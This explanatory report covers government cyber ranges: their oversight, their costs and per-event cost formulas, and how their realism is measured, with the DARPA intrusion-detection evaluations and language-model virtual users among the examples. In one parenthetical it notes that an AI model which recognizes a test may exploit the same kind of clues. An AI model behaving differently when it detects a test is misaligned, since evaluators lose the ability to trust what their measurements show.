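PCTE was still under development when GAO published its review in March 2019. The review found that many of the 133 teams that had officially reached "full operational capability" did not have all the trained people they needed. Commanders had put that milestone ahead of readiness. The services had also moved people from one team to another, which a better range cannot prevent, although it can give teams more practice. Slow security clearances and a heavy workload made the shortage worse.

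GAO also found that Cyber Command had no plan for establishing the independent assessors that its rules required for team training. Without these assessors, the command could not be sure that different teams were meeting the same standard. GAO made eight recommendations, including one to develop this plan, and the Pentagon agreed with them.

A different overseer checks whether military systems work in realistic conditions: the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). By early 2020, its staff were working with the PCTE programme, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon weapons tester hones in on cyber tools* (2020). Most of its later public findings concern the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a group of Cyber Command systems that includes PCTE:

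- **Fiscal 2021:** DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* chapter reported too little data for even a preliminary judgement of the architecture or its individual components.
- **Fiscal 2022:** The programmes continued separate tests, including early cybersecurity assessments, as DOT&E recorded.
- **Fiscal 2023:** Separate testing continued, and DOT&E promised a report on early use of the architecture for the first months of 2024.
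- **Fiscal 2024:** DOT&E did not publish that report, citing changes in how Cyber Command managed the architecture. It called operational testing of the components "insufficient" and again lacked the data to judge their performance.
- **Fiscal 2025:** PCTE underwent regular operational testing and tests of its resistance to cyberattack. DOT&E still had too little data to judge the whole architecture, which nobody had tested as one system.

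The 2025 entry is the most favourable to PCTE, but it gives no results, so the public reports don't establish whether PCTE trains people well. PCTE is hard to assess partly because its software is delivered in increments. DOT&E found that the services' test agencies could not keep up with such frequent changes, and in some cases operators or programme managers ran their own checks before release.

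Units on a shared platform can reuse one another's networks, but their services still run separate cyber courses. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (September 2025) found that some of these courses might overlap and recommended that the Pentagon consider merging similar ones.

### The automation planned for 2026

Cyber Command planned to automate more of PCTE in fiscal 2026, partly with AI. HigherGov's *Cyber Training Environment (CTE)*, a summary of the budget request, lists plans for rapid range generation, more advanced imitation of users and traffic, and automation of the opposing force and the helpdesk.

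Automating the opposing force would address a staff shortage that limited Millennium Challenge. Van Riper could not attack at night because the controllers lacked staff, and a team that logs in to PCTE at midnight may also have no one to play the attacker. The team can load a network in which an intruder has already left traces, but it needs a live opponent to learn how an intruder responds when its first route is blocked.

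Software could provide that opponent at any hour, but only if it can adapt. If it always tries the same three routes in the same order, the second team may succeed because the first told them what to expect. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* chapter warned of a "false sense of confidence" among forces that do not train in realistic cyber environments. A predictable opponent that is always available could add to that confidence.

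### Staffed facility or open platform?

At the National Cyber Range, specialist staff can build each network around one customer's question, but this takes time, and the next customer may want something quite different. PCTE's developers put more of their effort into common tools and content, which units can use repeatedly without waiting for specialists.

The staffed range is better suited to an unfamiliar weapon system or malware that nobody has analysed, while PCTE is better for skills that people need to practise often. If 20 teams defend the same imitation company, their commanders can also compare the results, which is difficult when every team has a different network. But a mistake in that company, such as an unrealistically weak password on the main server, will affect all 20 teams until someone corrects it.

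Reuse also makes it harder to tell whether a team has improved or remembers the exercise. A trainer can change the attacker's route and the location of the stolen files between runs, but must keep the difficulty about the same. Units that design their own events are also tempted to make them easy. At Fort Irwin, an observer from outside the unit helps prevent this. PCTE's users need an equivalent, so the missing assessors described in GAO's review matter as much as the software.

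## What do government cyber ranges cost to build and run?

DARPA's contracts for the National Cyber Range totaled about $96 million, including about $42 million to build and try out the winning prototype. Running the range then cost about $10 million a year at first and about $20 million a year by 2016. PCTE, the military's shared training platform, costs far more, at $149 million in 2025. Years here are US fiscal years, which begin on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

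### Ceilings, requests, appropriations and spending

Published figures for the same programme often differ because they come from different stages of the budget. The Pentagon requests money from Congress, which then appropriates a sum that the Pentagon may commit. The Pentagon spends the money as it signs contracts and pays its bills. A contract may also have a ceiling, which is the most the government can order under it, though the government may order much less.

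The requested, appropriated and "actual" amounts differ for the budget line that pays for the National Cyber Range. For 2025, the Pentagon requested about $209 million. Congress appropriated $192.8 million, according to HigherGov's *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC)*, a commercial summary of the line. The "actual" amount was $192.3 million, according to the Pentagon's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026). That amount is the money the Pentagon could commit for that year, which is not quite the same as spending because contractors may receive some of it later.

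The Pentagon can also move money after Congress has approved it. In 2016 it moved $0.6 million from the same line to research programmes for small businesses, according to the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), a form on which it explains its plans for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E). But it must ask Congress before moving more than $15 million, or 20% of the line if that is less, into or out of a research line, under the rules in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*.

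The table sorts the main figures by purpose.

| Purpose | Item | $ million | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | National Cyber Range: seven designs, 2009 | About 30 | Contract awards |
| Development | National Cyber Range: Lockheed Martin's prototype, 2010 | 30.8 | Contract award |
| Development | National Cyber Range: Johns Hopkins APL's prototype, 2010 | 24.8 | Contract award |
| Development | National Cyber Range: follow-on for Lockheed Martin | 10.8 | Contract award |
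| Yearly running | National Cyber Range, 2014 | 10.0 | Actual |
| Yearly running | National Cyber Range, 2015 | 10.3 | Actual |
| Yearly running | National Cyber Range, 2016 | 19.7 | Actual |
| Yearly running | National Cyber Range, 2017 | 20.8 | Request |
| Expansion | More ranges on the same design, 2018 | 56.1 | Request |
| Expansion | The same, 2018–2022 | 206.1 | Request and later plans |
| Development and support | PCTE's longer-term contract | 957.7 | Ceiling |
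| Yearly development | PCTE, 2025 | 149.1 | Actual |
| Yearly development | PCTE, 2026 | 125.0 | Appropriation |
| Yearly development | PCTE, 2027 | 120.8 | Request |

### Running the range costs more than building it

APL's losing prototype cost DARPA $24.8 million, or $24.7 million according to APL's announcement. Lockheed Martin's prototype cost $30.8 million, and the follow-on brought its total to $41.6 million.

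At the 2016 rate, running the range for just over two years cost as much as the winning prototype. Under plans the Pentagon published in 2017, running it from 2014 to 2022 would cost about $186 million, more than four times as much as the prototype. If a public testbed for AI agents needs a permanent staff, construction will probably be only a small part of its total cost too.

The National Cyber Range had no regular running budget in 2013, its first year under the Test Resource Management Center. DARPA contributed funds, as did the Pentagon's test and research offices and the Center's own investment programmes, according to the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015). The Pentagon added $12.25 million to its 2014 budget request so that the Center could run the range, according to the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification*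 (2013). The range received $10.0 million for that year.

Its budget almost doubled between 2015 and 2016. Demand was rising quickly. Customers used 82% of capacity over the whole of 2014, and 98% in the six months to December of that year. The Department of Defense planned to spend some of the 2016 budget of $19.7 million on adding capacity and replacing old hardware, so not all of it was a running cost.

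By 2016 the range was operating at 125% of its original capacity, and the Pentagon had decided to build more ranges like it. The $56.1 million requested for 2018 was for:

- installing computers and remote connections at the new sites;
- obtaining security accreditation;
- signing support contracts and hiring staff;
- starting work on a range for aircraft electronics;
- planning the replacement of ageing computers.

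The request and the plans for the four following years add up to $206 million, for which the Pentagon expected "well over four times" the capacity of the existing range. If that meant three more ranges of the same size, each would cost about $69 million, well above the $41.6 million for Lockheed's prototype. The comparison is rough, because the Pentagon also intended to start building in 2017, and some of the later money was for other work.

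As the new sites opened, money for expansion would fall from $56.1 million in 2018 to $20.8 million in 2022, while the running budget would rise from $20 million to $35 million. New capacity thus adds a permanent cost. The true increase in running costs may be more than $15 million, because the expansion budget was also paying for staff.

### The wider budget line also pays for other tests

Since 2014, the National Cyber Range has received its funding through a larger budget line, the Joint Mission Environment Test Capability. According to HigherGov, that line grew from $27.5 million in 2014 to $90.3 million in 2018, fell to $70.2 million in 2022, and rose to $188.7 million in 2023.

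The budget line also pays for distributed testing, which connects equipment at different sites for a single test, so its growth doesn't reflect the cost of cyber ranges alone. In 2016 the distributed testing part of the programme supported 70 events, including some for the F-35 fighter, a guided bomb and the Navy's missile defences. Its network had grown from four sites in 2007 to more than 100.

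The Pentagon's budget forms split the line into its parts. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Whole line | Running the National Cyber Range | Expansion | Distributed testing | Share for cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 (actual) | 27.5 | 10.0 | 0 | 17.5 | 36% |
| 2016 (actual) | 39.5 | 19.7 | 0 | 19.9 | 50% |
| 2018 (request) | 91.1 | 20.0 | 56.1 | 15.0 | 84% |

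The share more than doubled in four years, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the $188.7 million went to cyber ranges in 2023.

The columns don't fully separate cyber range spending from other spending either. Money for distributed testing also paid for Regional Service Delivery Points, which are banks of computers that host virtual networks and generate traffic for cyber tests. The Department of Defense set up two more in 2016 and planned a fifth for 2017. The whole budget line therefore overstates what the Pentagon spends on cyber ranges, while the National Cyber Range's own budget leaves out some equipment that does much the same job.

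For 2026, Congress appropriated $189.7 million for the budget line, compared with a request of $210.9 million. The Department of War plans to add a one-off $250 million from a separate law, Public Law 119-21, for a total of $439.7 million. Its 2027 request of $234.7 million is 24% more than the regular 2026 appropriation, but 47% less than the total with the one-off money.

The $250 million may have little to do with cyber ranges. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025) lists a request for $128 million from the same law for a "digital test environment" at the Test Resource Management Center, which could be part of the $250 million. But the Center also invests through other budget lines, including one for test science and technology that was due to receive $713 million from the law.

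### What PCTE costs

PCTE's longer-term contract has a ceiling of $957.7 million, which limits possible orders over several years. Lockheed's awards for the prototype and the follow-on paid for one particular job, so it is misleading to compare them with the ceiling, which is about 23 times their value.

The yearly figures are more informative than the contract's ceiling. The Pentagon requested $158.3 million for 2025, according to HigherGov, and the actual amount was $149.1 million. Congress appropriated $125.0 million for 2026, and the Pentagon requested $120.8 million for 2027. The 2025 actual amount, the 2026 appropriation and the 2027 request total $395 million, about 41% of the ceiling, and not all of that money has to go through this contract.

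The Pentagon classes all this spending as development, in a category for components and prototypes, although military teams already train on PCTE. According to HigherGov, the work includes support for building training scenarios, certifying teams and rehearsing real missions. Some of this would count as running costs elsewhere, so PCTE's budget is not directly comparable with the National Cyber Range's $20 million. The totals also don't show why PCTE's budget is shrinking. Its basic software may need less work, or it may have lost funding to other programmes.

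### What does one event cost?

The Department of Defense counted 58 events on the National Cyber Range in 2016, which allows a simple estimate:

$19.65 million ÷ 58 events = about $339,000 per event

The same calculation for 2014, with $10.0 million and 20 events, gives $500,000 per event. The average fell by about a third, but not necessarily because the range became more efficient. The average event may have become easier to prepare, because staff can reuse much of a network when an event recurs. For 2016, the Pentagon planned a monthly Cyber Command event called Cyber Knight and another monthly event for its test office, which alone would make 24 events.

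Events also differ greatly in length, so time on the equipment is a fairer measure. The range had four test beds and operated for about ten and a half months in 2016, or roughly 180 test-bed weeks. If all four were always in use, each test-bed week cost about $110,000, so a ten-week test cost about $1.1 million. Training used 53% of the range's capacity that year, so its share of the running budget was about $10.4 million.

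The estimate of $339,000 leaves out the original construction of the range and the wages of the customers' own staff, who help plan the event and may supply the attackers. But it overstates the cost per event in an ordinary year, because the range closed for refitting in the last quarter and lost about six weeks. At the same pace, a full year would have had about 66 events, at $296,000 each.

### A general formula

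A fuller estimate spreads the cost of building the range over the years it will last, which accountants call amortising it:

cost per event = (F + B ÷ L) ÷ N + V

Here F is the fixed annual cost of running the range, B is the cost of building it, L is the number of years it lasts, and N is the number of events per year. V is the cost specific to one event, such as special equipment and the customer's staff.

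The result depends heavily on which building costs are counted and how long the range is assumed to last. The table uses the 2016 running budget and 58 events, and leaves out V.

| Building cost included | Assumed life | Cost per event before V |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $339,000 |
| Winning prototype and follow-on, $41.6 million | 10 years | $411,000 |
| Winning prototype and follow-on, $41.6 million | 5 years | $482,000 |
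| All DARPA's contracts, about $96 million | 10 years | $505,000 |

The $41.6 million is the better starting point for copying an existing design. A government that wants several teams to compete, as DARPA did, should include the cost of the losing designs. A stricter calculation would also move the computers bought in 2016 from F to B, because they would last for several years.

Suppose the military office testing the intrusion detector from earlier sections sends five people to work on the event for ten weeks, at $4,000 per person per week, and spends $30,000 on software licences. With these invented figures, V is $230,000. Adding the $411,000 in the table brings the cost of the event to $641,000, nearly twice the first estimate. This total is the same whether or not the office has to pay the range's share.

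The number of events matters just as much. With 29 events instead of 58, the average cost per event would rise from $411,000 to about $821,000, because the range would still need its staff and premises. The average is also a poor guide to the cost of one more event. An extra event adds little more than V if a test bed is free, but on a full range it has to displace another event or wait for new equipment.

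### What makes a range expensive?

The National Cyber Range's growth suggests that computers are not the main expense. In 2014 it could support four events at once and up to about 50,000 virtual nodes, on a budget of $10.0 million. After the refit it could support eight events and about 250,000 nodes, and the budget request for 2017 was $20.8 million. The yearly cost per node fell from $200 to $83, but the cost per simultaneous event hardly changed, from $2.5 million to $2.6 million. This pattern would be expected if each event needs its own engineers and rooms. However, two years are too few to establish a rule, and the event and node counts are maximum capacities rather than actual use.

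Skilled staff are expensive, and most customers need them to run an event. If one engineer costs $250,000 a year with overheads (an invented but plausible figure), the whole 2014 budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers or premises. They are also hard to recruit. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, has called for more investment in hiring, training and keeping people skilled in cyber operations, software and AI.

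Secure sites add costs that continue after construction. Each new site needs accreditation from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and existing sites need periodic reassessment. The range closed in 2016 partly to prepare for a reassessment, which it planned to complete with formal test runs in early 2017. The Center also had to look for sites with enough power, network connections and qualified workers nearby. An AI agent testbed without secret data could avoid much of this expense, but would still have to pay for a reliable sandbox.

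Custom environments are expensive because one customer's network may be of little use to the next. In 2014, for example, the staff set up wireless testing and used it for a classified customer. They later planned trial events with industrial control systems and aircraft electronics, which need equipment that an ordinary office network doesn't have. To reduce such work, the Pentagon planned a central library of red, blue and gray environments that later events could reuse. In the formula, a library lowers V for customers who can use it but raises F, because someone has to maintain it.

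Replacing hardware costs less than the computers' capacity might suggest, but it has to be done often. The Department of Defense planned to begin replacing the range's equipment in 2015 and did a major refit in 2016. Its plans for 2017 included replacing other computers that were nearing the end of their lives. If computers last five years, a range should set aside a fifth of their price each year. Otherwise it will have to pay for them all at once, in a year when it may also have to close for several weeks.

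## How realistic are cyber ranges, and how is realism measured?

Cyber ranges usually copy computers well but human behavior badly. This may not matter for tests that depend very little on how people behave, but builders can be wrong about what a test depends on. In the best-documented failure, a program too simple to protect a real network scored about as well as the leading research systems of 1999, because the imitation traffic differed from real traffic in ways that revealed the attacks.

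### Four kinds of fidelity

The imitation company from the first section could be realistic in some respects and unrealistic in others. Four matter most:

- Machines and topology: whether the computers run the same software as the real ones, with the same settings and connections.
- Traffic: whether the data on the network has the volume, timing, variety and errors of real data.
- Human behaviour: whether the virtual employees work, rest, make mistakes and react to events as real staff do.
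- Adversary: whether the attacker has the skill, tools and patience of the intruders the company actually faces.

Machines are the easiest to copy, because engineers can install the same software that the real company uses and compare the settings one by one. People are harder. DARPA wanted the National Cyber Range to imitate "human behavior and frailties", as Computerwoche reported, but engineers have no specification to check simulated employees against. Adversaries are harder still, because the builders may never have seen the one they fear, and a real one changes its methods when the defences change.

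Reproducing machines accurately also makes their network traffic more realistic. *Simulations in Cyber-Security* (2018), a review of ways to model attackers, defenders and users, gives the example of a browser that starts loading a page when the mouse pointer moves towards its link, causing erratic bursts of data. A purely simulated network would probably miss these bursts because it generates traffic from assumed statistical distributions. An emulated network runs the real browser, so it can produce them if the virtual user moves the mouse instead of going directly to the next address.

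But real software can cause artefacts of its own when its surroundings are artificial. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulated office network at the defence company Thales. The browsers tried to send usage data to an outside service but could not look up its address. In one recording, address lookups made up about 216,000 of the 238,000 flows (exchanges of data between two machines). Access to the real internet might have prevented this, but it would have made the range less isolated.

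### The DARPA intrusion-detection evaluations

In 1998 and 1999, DARPA paid MIT Lincoln Laboratory to compare research systems for detecting intrusions. The laboratory could not easily hand out recordings of a real network, because they would have contained private emails and passwords. Instead it invented an Air Force base called Eyrie, generated its users' traffic with software, added attacks and recorded the result.

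*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) describes how the second evaluation worked. Eight organizations, with 18 detection systems between them, received three weeks of recordings for development. Three months later they received two more weeks, containing 201 attacks, and sent back lists of alarms. The laboratory ranked the systems by the share they detected of the attacks they were designed to detect, allowing each at most 100 false alarms. The top four detected 40% to 55%.

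For realism, Lincoln's engineers took the mix of protocols and the hourly traffic from a real Air Force base, imitated English word patterns in emails, and added errors on purpose.

McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that nobody had shown that this traffic would cause the same false alarms as real traffic. The objection was serious because the scores depended on false alarms. He concentrated on the 1998 evaluation, where he found several reasons for doubt:

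- The base was too quiet. On the four days he checked, its traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, although it supposedly had hundreds of workstations. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500.
- The mix of attacks was wrong. Probes, in which an attacker looks for weaknesses, were by far the most common attacks on real networks. At Eyrie they were only 64 of about 300.
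- Apart from probes, the attacks hit only a handful of machines. A developer could have reduced false alarms by ignoring all the others, though McHugh accused nobody of doing so.
- The traffic was apparently too clean. Real networks carry a good deal of harmless but malformed data, which can look suspicious.

McHugh had little public information to work from, and he could not show how much these faults had changed the results. Mahoney and Chan later showed this for anomaly detectors, which learn what is normal on a network and raise an alarm at anything else.

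### A detector that should have failed

Mahoney and Chan wrote a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It examined only one byte, a number from 0 to 255, in the first packet of each incoming connection. During training it recorded which values appeared. After that, it raised an alarm whenever a new value appeared, unless another new value had appeared within the previous minute.

They used the first two weeks of recordings to find promising bytes, trained the detector on the third week, and tested it on the last two, which contained evidence of 177 attacks. The best version, which used the third byte of the sender's internet address, detected 79 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms, making it competitive with the top systems of 1999.

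Part of a visitor's network address should reveal almost nothing about the visitor's intentions, since a real public web server gets new visitors all day. At Eyrie it was revealing, because only 29 outside computers had contacted the base in the attack-free weeks, so a newcomer was quite likely to be an attacker.

To test the detector on a more realistic network, Mahoney and Chan mixed the recordings with equal durations of traffic from a server at their university. The same version now detected no attacks and raised no false alarms, presumably because the real traffic had already used every value of that byte during training. A version that looked at part of the destination port number still detected four attacks, but its false alarms rose from none to 1,664.

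They also compared the training traffic with the university's traffic directly:

| Feature of incoming traffic | Different values at Eyrie | Different values at the university |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of outside computers | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time-to-live counter, which limits how far a packet can travel | 9 | 177 |
| Window size, which limits how much data a sender may have in transit | 7 | 523 |
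| Browsers and other programs requesting web pages | 5 | 807 |
| Keywords in web requests | 6 | 72 |

Some of the keywords at the university were misspelled, including "Connnection" with three n's. Eyrie's programs never made such mistakes.

The comparison has limits because the university traffic came mainly from one server, included about four times as many connections, and was three years newer, so some of its variety reflects newer software. Neither the age difference nor the larger sample comes close to explaining an 860-fold gap in the number of outside addresses.

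Some artefacts came from the equipment. One of Mahoney and Chan's earlier detectors found many attacks because the hostile packets had a time-to-live counter one lower than that of the background traffic. They believe Lincoln generated the attacks and the background traffic on different physical machines, so the detector was partly detecting which machine sent a packet.

Such faults can spread when many researchers share the same data. The 1998 recordings became the basis of a machine-learning competition with 25 participants, and people were still testing detectors on them in 2003. Mahoney and Chan proposed mixing in real traffic. When they did this, five detectors found fewer attacks, but for more plausible reasons. However, laboratories can seldom share real traffic, for the same privacy reasons that led Lincoln to invent Eyrie, so results from different laboratories are hard to compare.

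### From scripted users to language models

*Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* (Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, 2001) reports that Lincoln Laboratory built LARIAT to extend these evaluations. LARIAT's virtual users, introduced in the first section, operate real applications. This avoids some of Eyrie's faults, because the mail program and the browser supply details that a programmer might forget, but someone still has to decide what the users do all day.

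Cyber ranges usually simulate users with a timeline of actions. In the simplest kind, a virtual accountant might open the mailbox at 9:00, edit a spreadsheet at 9:20 and click a malicious link at 10:40. In *ACTING* (2026), a platform for linking ranges, organizers still list each virtual user's actions and their times before the exercise, and trainers can change the list during the exercise.

GHOSTS, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives each virtual user a role and has it operate real software. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) describes a factory testbed that uses GHOSTS for five roles, including an ordinary office worker, an engineer, and an office worker who falls for an attack. For each role, the builders had to work out what the person would know, when they would act, how long each action would take and who they would write to. An outside engineer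 has to guess at these details, which a factory's own staff might easily supply.

A fixed timeline makes a test easy to repeat, but a detector or a human defender may learn the pattern, so many programs add randomness. Hürten and colleagues' software, Droids, builds each user from three kinds of job. Primitive jobs perform single actions, such as opening a web page. Stochastic jobs randomly vary the actions and waiting times. Composite jobs run other jobs in sequence or at the same time. The accountant might open the mailbox at 8:53 one day and 9:11 the next, and sometimes skip the spreadsheet.

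Random choices make the scripted accountant less predictable, but it still doesn't act for reasons. If the file server fails, 38 real employees will stop saving files, write to one another and call the helpdesk, while 38 random scripts will keep trying to save files unless a programmer foresaw the failure.

A language model can read a message about a failure and change its plans. *Chimera* (2025) describes a simulated company in which language models play developers, analysts and administrators, to produce data for detecting employees who turn against their employer. Even the honest simulated employees can cause harm by acting on a phishing email or a colleague's misleading message, and nobody has to script these actions in advance.

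A language model standing in for an employee may not make the same mistakes as a person. If it recognizes every fraudulent invoice, an attack that would succeed against the real accounts department will fail on the range. If it obeys any confidently worded email, the range will make the company look more vulnerable than it is. Builders can check for such differences only by comparing the model with real staff.

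Language models also make tests harder to repeat. The version of GHOSTS that uses generative AI can produce a different outcome each time, so two detectors tested one after the other may not be tested on the same activity. The laboratory could record one day of activity and play it to both detectors, as Lincoln did, but recorded users cannot react when a detector blocks something.

### Measuring how human a virtual user looks

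Despite this work on virtual users, there was no standard way to measure their realism, according to *PHASE* (Lamp, Hiser and colleagues, 2025). The paper's program, also called PHASE, evaluates a virtual user from its network traffic alone. It needs no software on the virtual user's machine, so the measurement does not add artefacts to the range.

Lamp and colleagues recorded connection logs on a university network over three terms. The logs showed when each device connected, for how long and how much data it exchanged, but not the content. Five people who knew the network then labelled the devices as human (desktops and laptops) or non-human (printers, thermostats and servers). The researchers left out phones, whose addresses kept changing.

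For each device, they combined a day's connections into 1,440 records, one per minute. They then trained one neural network per term to distinguish human from non-human activity, and tested each network on data held back from training.

| Term | Days recorded | Human devices | Non-human devices | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 51 | 50 | 229 | 97.0% | 79.2% |
| Fall 2024 | 125 | 103 | 250 | 93.9% | 90.5% |
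| Spring 2025 | 115 | 117 | 258 | 95.4% | 85.4% |

Precision is the share of "human" verdicts that were correct, so about one in five "human" verdicts in summer was wrong. The summer accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because labelling every device non-human would have been correct for about 82% of them. But accuracy was still 98.0% when the researchers gave both groups equal weight, so the high accuracy was not simply a result of one group being larger.

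They then scored virtual users from a widely used program, the MITRE Caldera Human Plugin. They ran 14 copies with the default settings, which have the users browse the web, visit YouTube and type commands at random intervals. A score of 0.5 or more means "probably human". The virtual users averaged between 0.24 and 0.31, depending on which term's network scored them. At 3:31 in the afternoon, for example, they made too few connections and exchanged too little data.

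In a revised version, each virtual user took an hour's break after a random number of tasks, and the scores from all three networks rose. This is somewhat surprising, since the problem had been too little traffic, and Lamp and colleagues say that breaks alone do not make activity look human. They credit the improvement to subtler changes in the timing, direction and volume of the data.

The low scores are good evidence that the virtual users' traffic did not resemble that of the university's desktops and laptops, but weaker evidence that the virtual users behaved unlike people. The virtual users ran on a server version of Linux, inside a server cluster, and PHASE had been trained to class servers as non-human. It also gave weight to the hours after midnight, when, the researchers suggest, computers were probably installing updates. The scores may therefore reflect the type of machine as well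 as the absence of a person, much as Mahoney and Chan's detector responded to the machine that sent the attacks. Scoring real people at work on the same virtual machines would help to separate these effects.

The researchers used the same trained networks to decide what to change in the virtual users and to evaluate the revised version. The virtual users may have become more humanlike, or only better at being classified as human by PHASE. A network trained at another organization would provide a fairer test.

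### Is realistic traffic a priority on only 8% of ranges?

Lamp and colleagues also write that only about 8% of surveyed cyber ranges prioritize realistic traffic. They cite *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds*, but that review does not report how many ranges do so. In the review, 8% is the share of ranges that run experiments as an "overlay" on other networks, and also the share that have each of three unusual combinations of teams.

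The review covers 44 ranges but lists teams for only 12 of them, so the 8% figure for teams represents a single range. The 9% that the first section mentioned as having red, blue and gray teams is also a single range, the National Cyber Range. Neglect of realistic traffic may well be common, but neither percentage is evidence of it.

### Testing whether a result carries over

Another way to check realism is to change the environment and see whether a result still holds. Hürten and colleagues trained a detector on one recording of their emulated office and tested it on others. On data like its training data, it recognized all the flows in which the attacker sent stolen data out of the company and 99.6% of those in which the attacker moved between machines. It did worse on two other stages of the attack, mostly because it confused them with each other.

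The detector's performance collapsed when the mix of traffic changed. Hürten and colleagues say that even minor changes can cause this, but their largest change was substantial. In the recording full of failed address lookups, 90% of flows used UDP, the protocol that carried those lookups, compared with 20% in the training data. The result still shows that a near-perfect score on one imitation network may be a poor predictor of performance on another. It cannot show how the detector would do on a real network, because every recording came from the same emulated office.

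### What the Pentagon's testers still lack

Military testers have larger budgets than these researchers but report similar gaps. The latest edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the Pentagon test office's list of what it needs, asks for:

- ranges that can generate neutral traffic, malicious traffic and whole scenarios, to test the tools with which military staff monitor and fight on networks;
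- networks that represent the intended targets;
- stand-ins for adversaries' systems;
- emulation of opposing forces.

DOT&E wants the target networks on the list for testing "cyberspace effects", which include attacks on other countries' networks. Machines are the easiest thing to copy, but engineers can't compare settings one by one on a network they are not allowed to see. The list is a request for investment and does not measure how far existing ranges fall short.

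Getting official approval for even a good model can take a long time. The Pentagon requires verification (checking that a model works as its designers intended), validation (checking that it matches reality well enough for its purpose) and accreditation (officially approving it for that purpose). One of the Pentagon's most ambitious models is the Joint Simulation Environment, which it uses for the F-35 and other modern fighters. The simulator can include defences too dense, advanced or secret for an outdoor range.

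An earlier edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* called for continuous verification, validation and accreditation of the simulator, because aircraft, weapons and battlefields keep changing. In the latest edition, DOT&E still wants more aircraft, weapons and radar-like emitters on both sides, enough to represent the first night of a war against a comparable power. It also wants the simulator to include advanced cyberattacks, and each of these additions will need its own checks.

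DOT&E also reports that rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated, detailed models of them. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. The testers could presumably have built others more quickly, but would have had less reason to trust them.

### How much realism does a test need?

Researchers can still use a range to answer many questions well even if its virtual employees are unrealistic. For example, the laboratory needs the right server software and a working attack to test whether an update closes a known hole in the company's file server, but it doesn't need virtual employees.

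Realism can make a recording less useful for training a detector. When Hürten and colleagues used realistic delays between actions, only 1.5% of the flows were malicious. For their main recording they chose other delays, which raised the share to 9.2% and gave the detector more attacks to learn from. That choice was sensible for training, but the recording would be a poor basis for estimating how many false alarms a real office would get.

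McHugh accepted this kind of simplification because experimenters often use contrived conditions to keep other influences out. His answer to whether Eyrie's faults mattered was "Perhaps and perhaps not." But he said the experimenter has to show that the artificial conditions did not change the outcome, for example with a small pilot study, and Lincoln had published no such study.

It is hard to know in advance what the outcome depends on. Few people planning the 1999 evaluation would have thought to check the third byte of the sender's address. The risk is greatest with systems that learn, because they can exploit any difference between attacks and ordinary traffic, even an unintended one (an AI model that recognizes a test may use similar clues). A detector that looks for the known text of a particular attack is less exposed because it ignores most such differences.

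Mahoney and Chan's work suggests two inexpensive checks. The first is to run a system that ought to fail. If it scores well, the score probably reflects an artefact of the test. The second is to change a suspicious feature and repeat the test. In the imitation company, for example, three nodes stand in for the whole internet. The laboratory could give them thousands of different addresses for one run and see whether the detector's score changes. If it does, the imitation internet needs more work before anyone relies on the result. If it doesn't, the money may be better spent on other improvements, such as giving the virtual employees old mail.

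## Who may use a range, and who pays?

Military users pay nothing for time on the National Cyber Range itself, so officials ration it by priority instead of price. University testbeds are also free to most users, but they admit many more people and let them publish their findings. Other ranges sell access or share equipment through a federation.

| Model | Who gets in | Who pays | How long users wait | What users may publish |
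|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central classified facility | Defence offices and military units with cleared staff | A central budget, plus the users' own costs | Until the event gets a place on the schedule | Often nothing, because results may be secret |
| Open academic testbed | Researchers, teachers and students | Mainly a research agency | Not long, if the equipment is free | Their own results |
| Federation | Customers whom the member ranges accept | Depends on the members; often the customer | Until one or more members have room | What every range involved permits |
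| Commercial range | Customers whom the company accepts | The customer | Briefly for a ready-made range, longer for a custom one | What the contract permits |

### Why free range time runs short

The Test Resource Management Center pays for the National Cyber Range out of its own budget. Customers use the range for free but pay for their own staff, travel and any special equipment. A board meets monthly to set the schedule. The Marine Corps range in Virginia is also free, according to *Cyber Workforce Development*, but users need a military smart card to open its website.

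A range can be free to use and still restrict who may use it. When the National Cyber Range held an introductory day in Orlando in March 2017, visitors had to be government staff or contractors who advise them, and they needed at least a Secret clearance, according to a briefing from the range.

When range time is free, customers have little reason to ask for less of it. In 2016, a test bed cost very roughly $110,000 a week to run. An office that would gain only $20,000 from a week on it still has reason to apply if its own costs are below $20,000, but it would drop out if it had to pay the $110,000. Without a price, the board has to judge whose event matters most, and every applicant has a reason to call its own event urgent. An office that asks the range's staff to do most of the work also takes up the time of scarce engineers.

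Charging users also has drawbacks. The managers of a weapons programme may not want to find faults that will delay it, and a fee would give them an excuse to skip the test. The crews who will depend on the weapon gain most from the test, but they don't control the programme's budget. Fees would also favour well-funded programmes over urgent ones.

By 2016 the range was running above its original capacity, and more than half of its use was for training. In *Addressing the Infrastructure Needs for Cybersecurity T&E* (Ferguson, 2017), a Center official reported that the range had "never turned down a training requirement". Because the range was full, accepting all training probably meant that some tests had to be delayed, scaled down or moved elsewhere.

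Queueing theory gives a rough idea of how waiting times grow as a range fills up. Suppose a range has several identical test beds, and that requests arrive at random and events vary randomly in length. The average wait is then:

wait = C × T ÷ (m × (1 − u))

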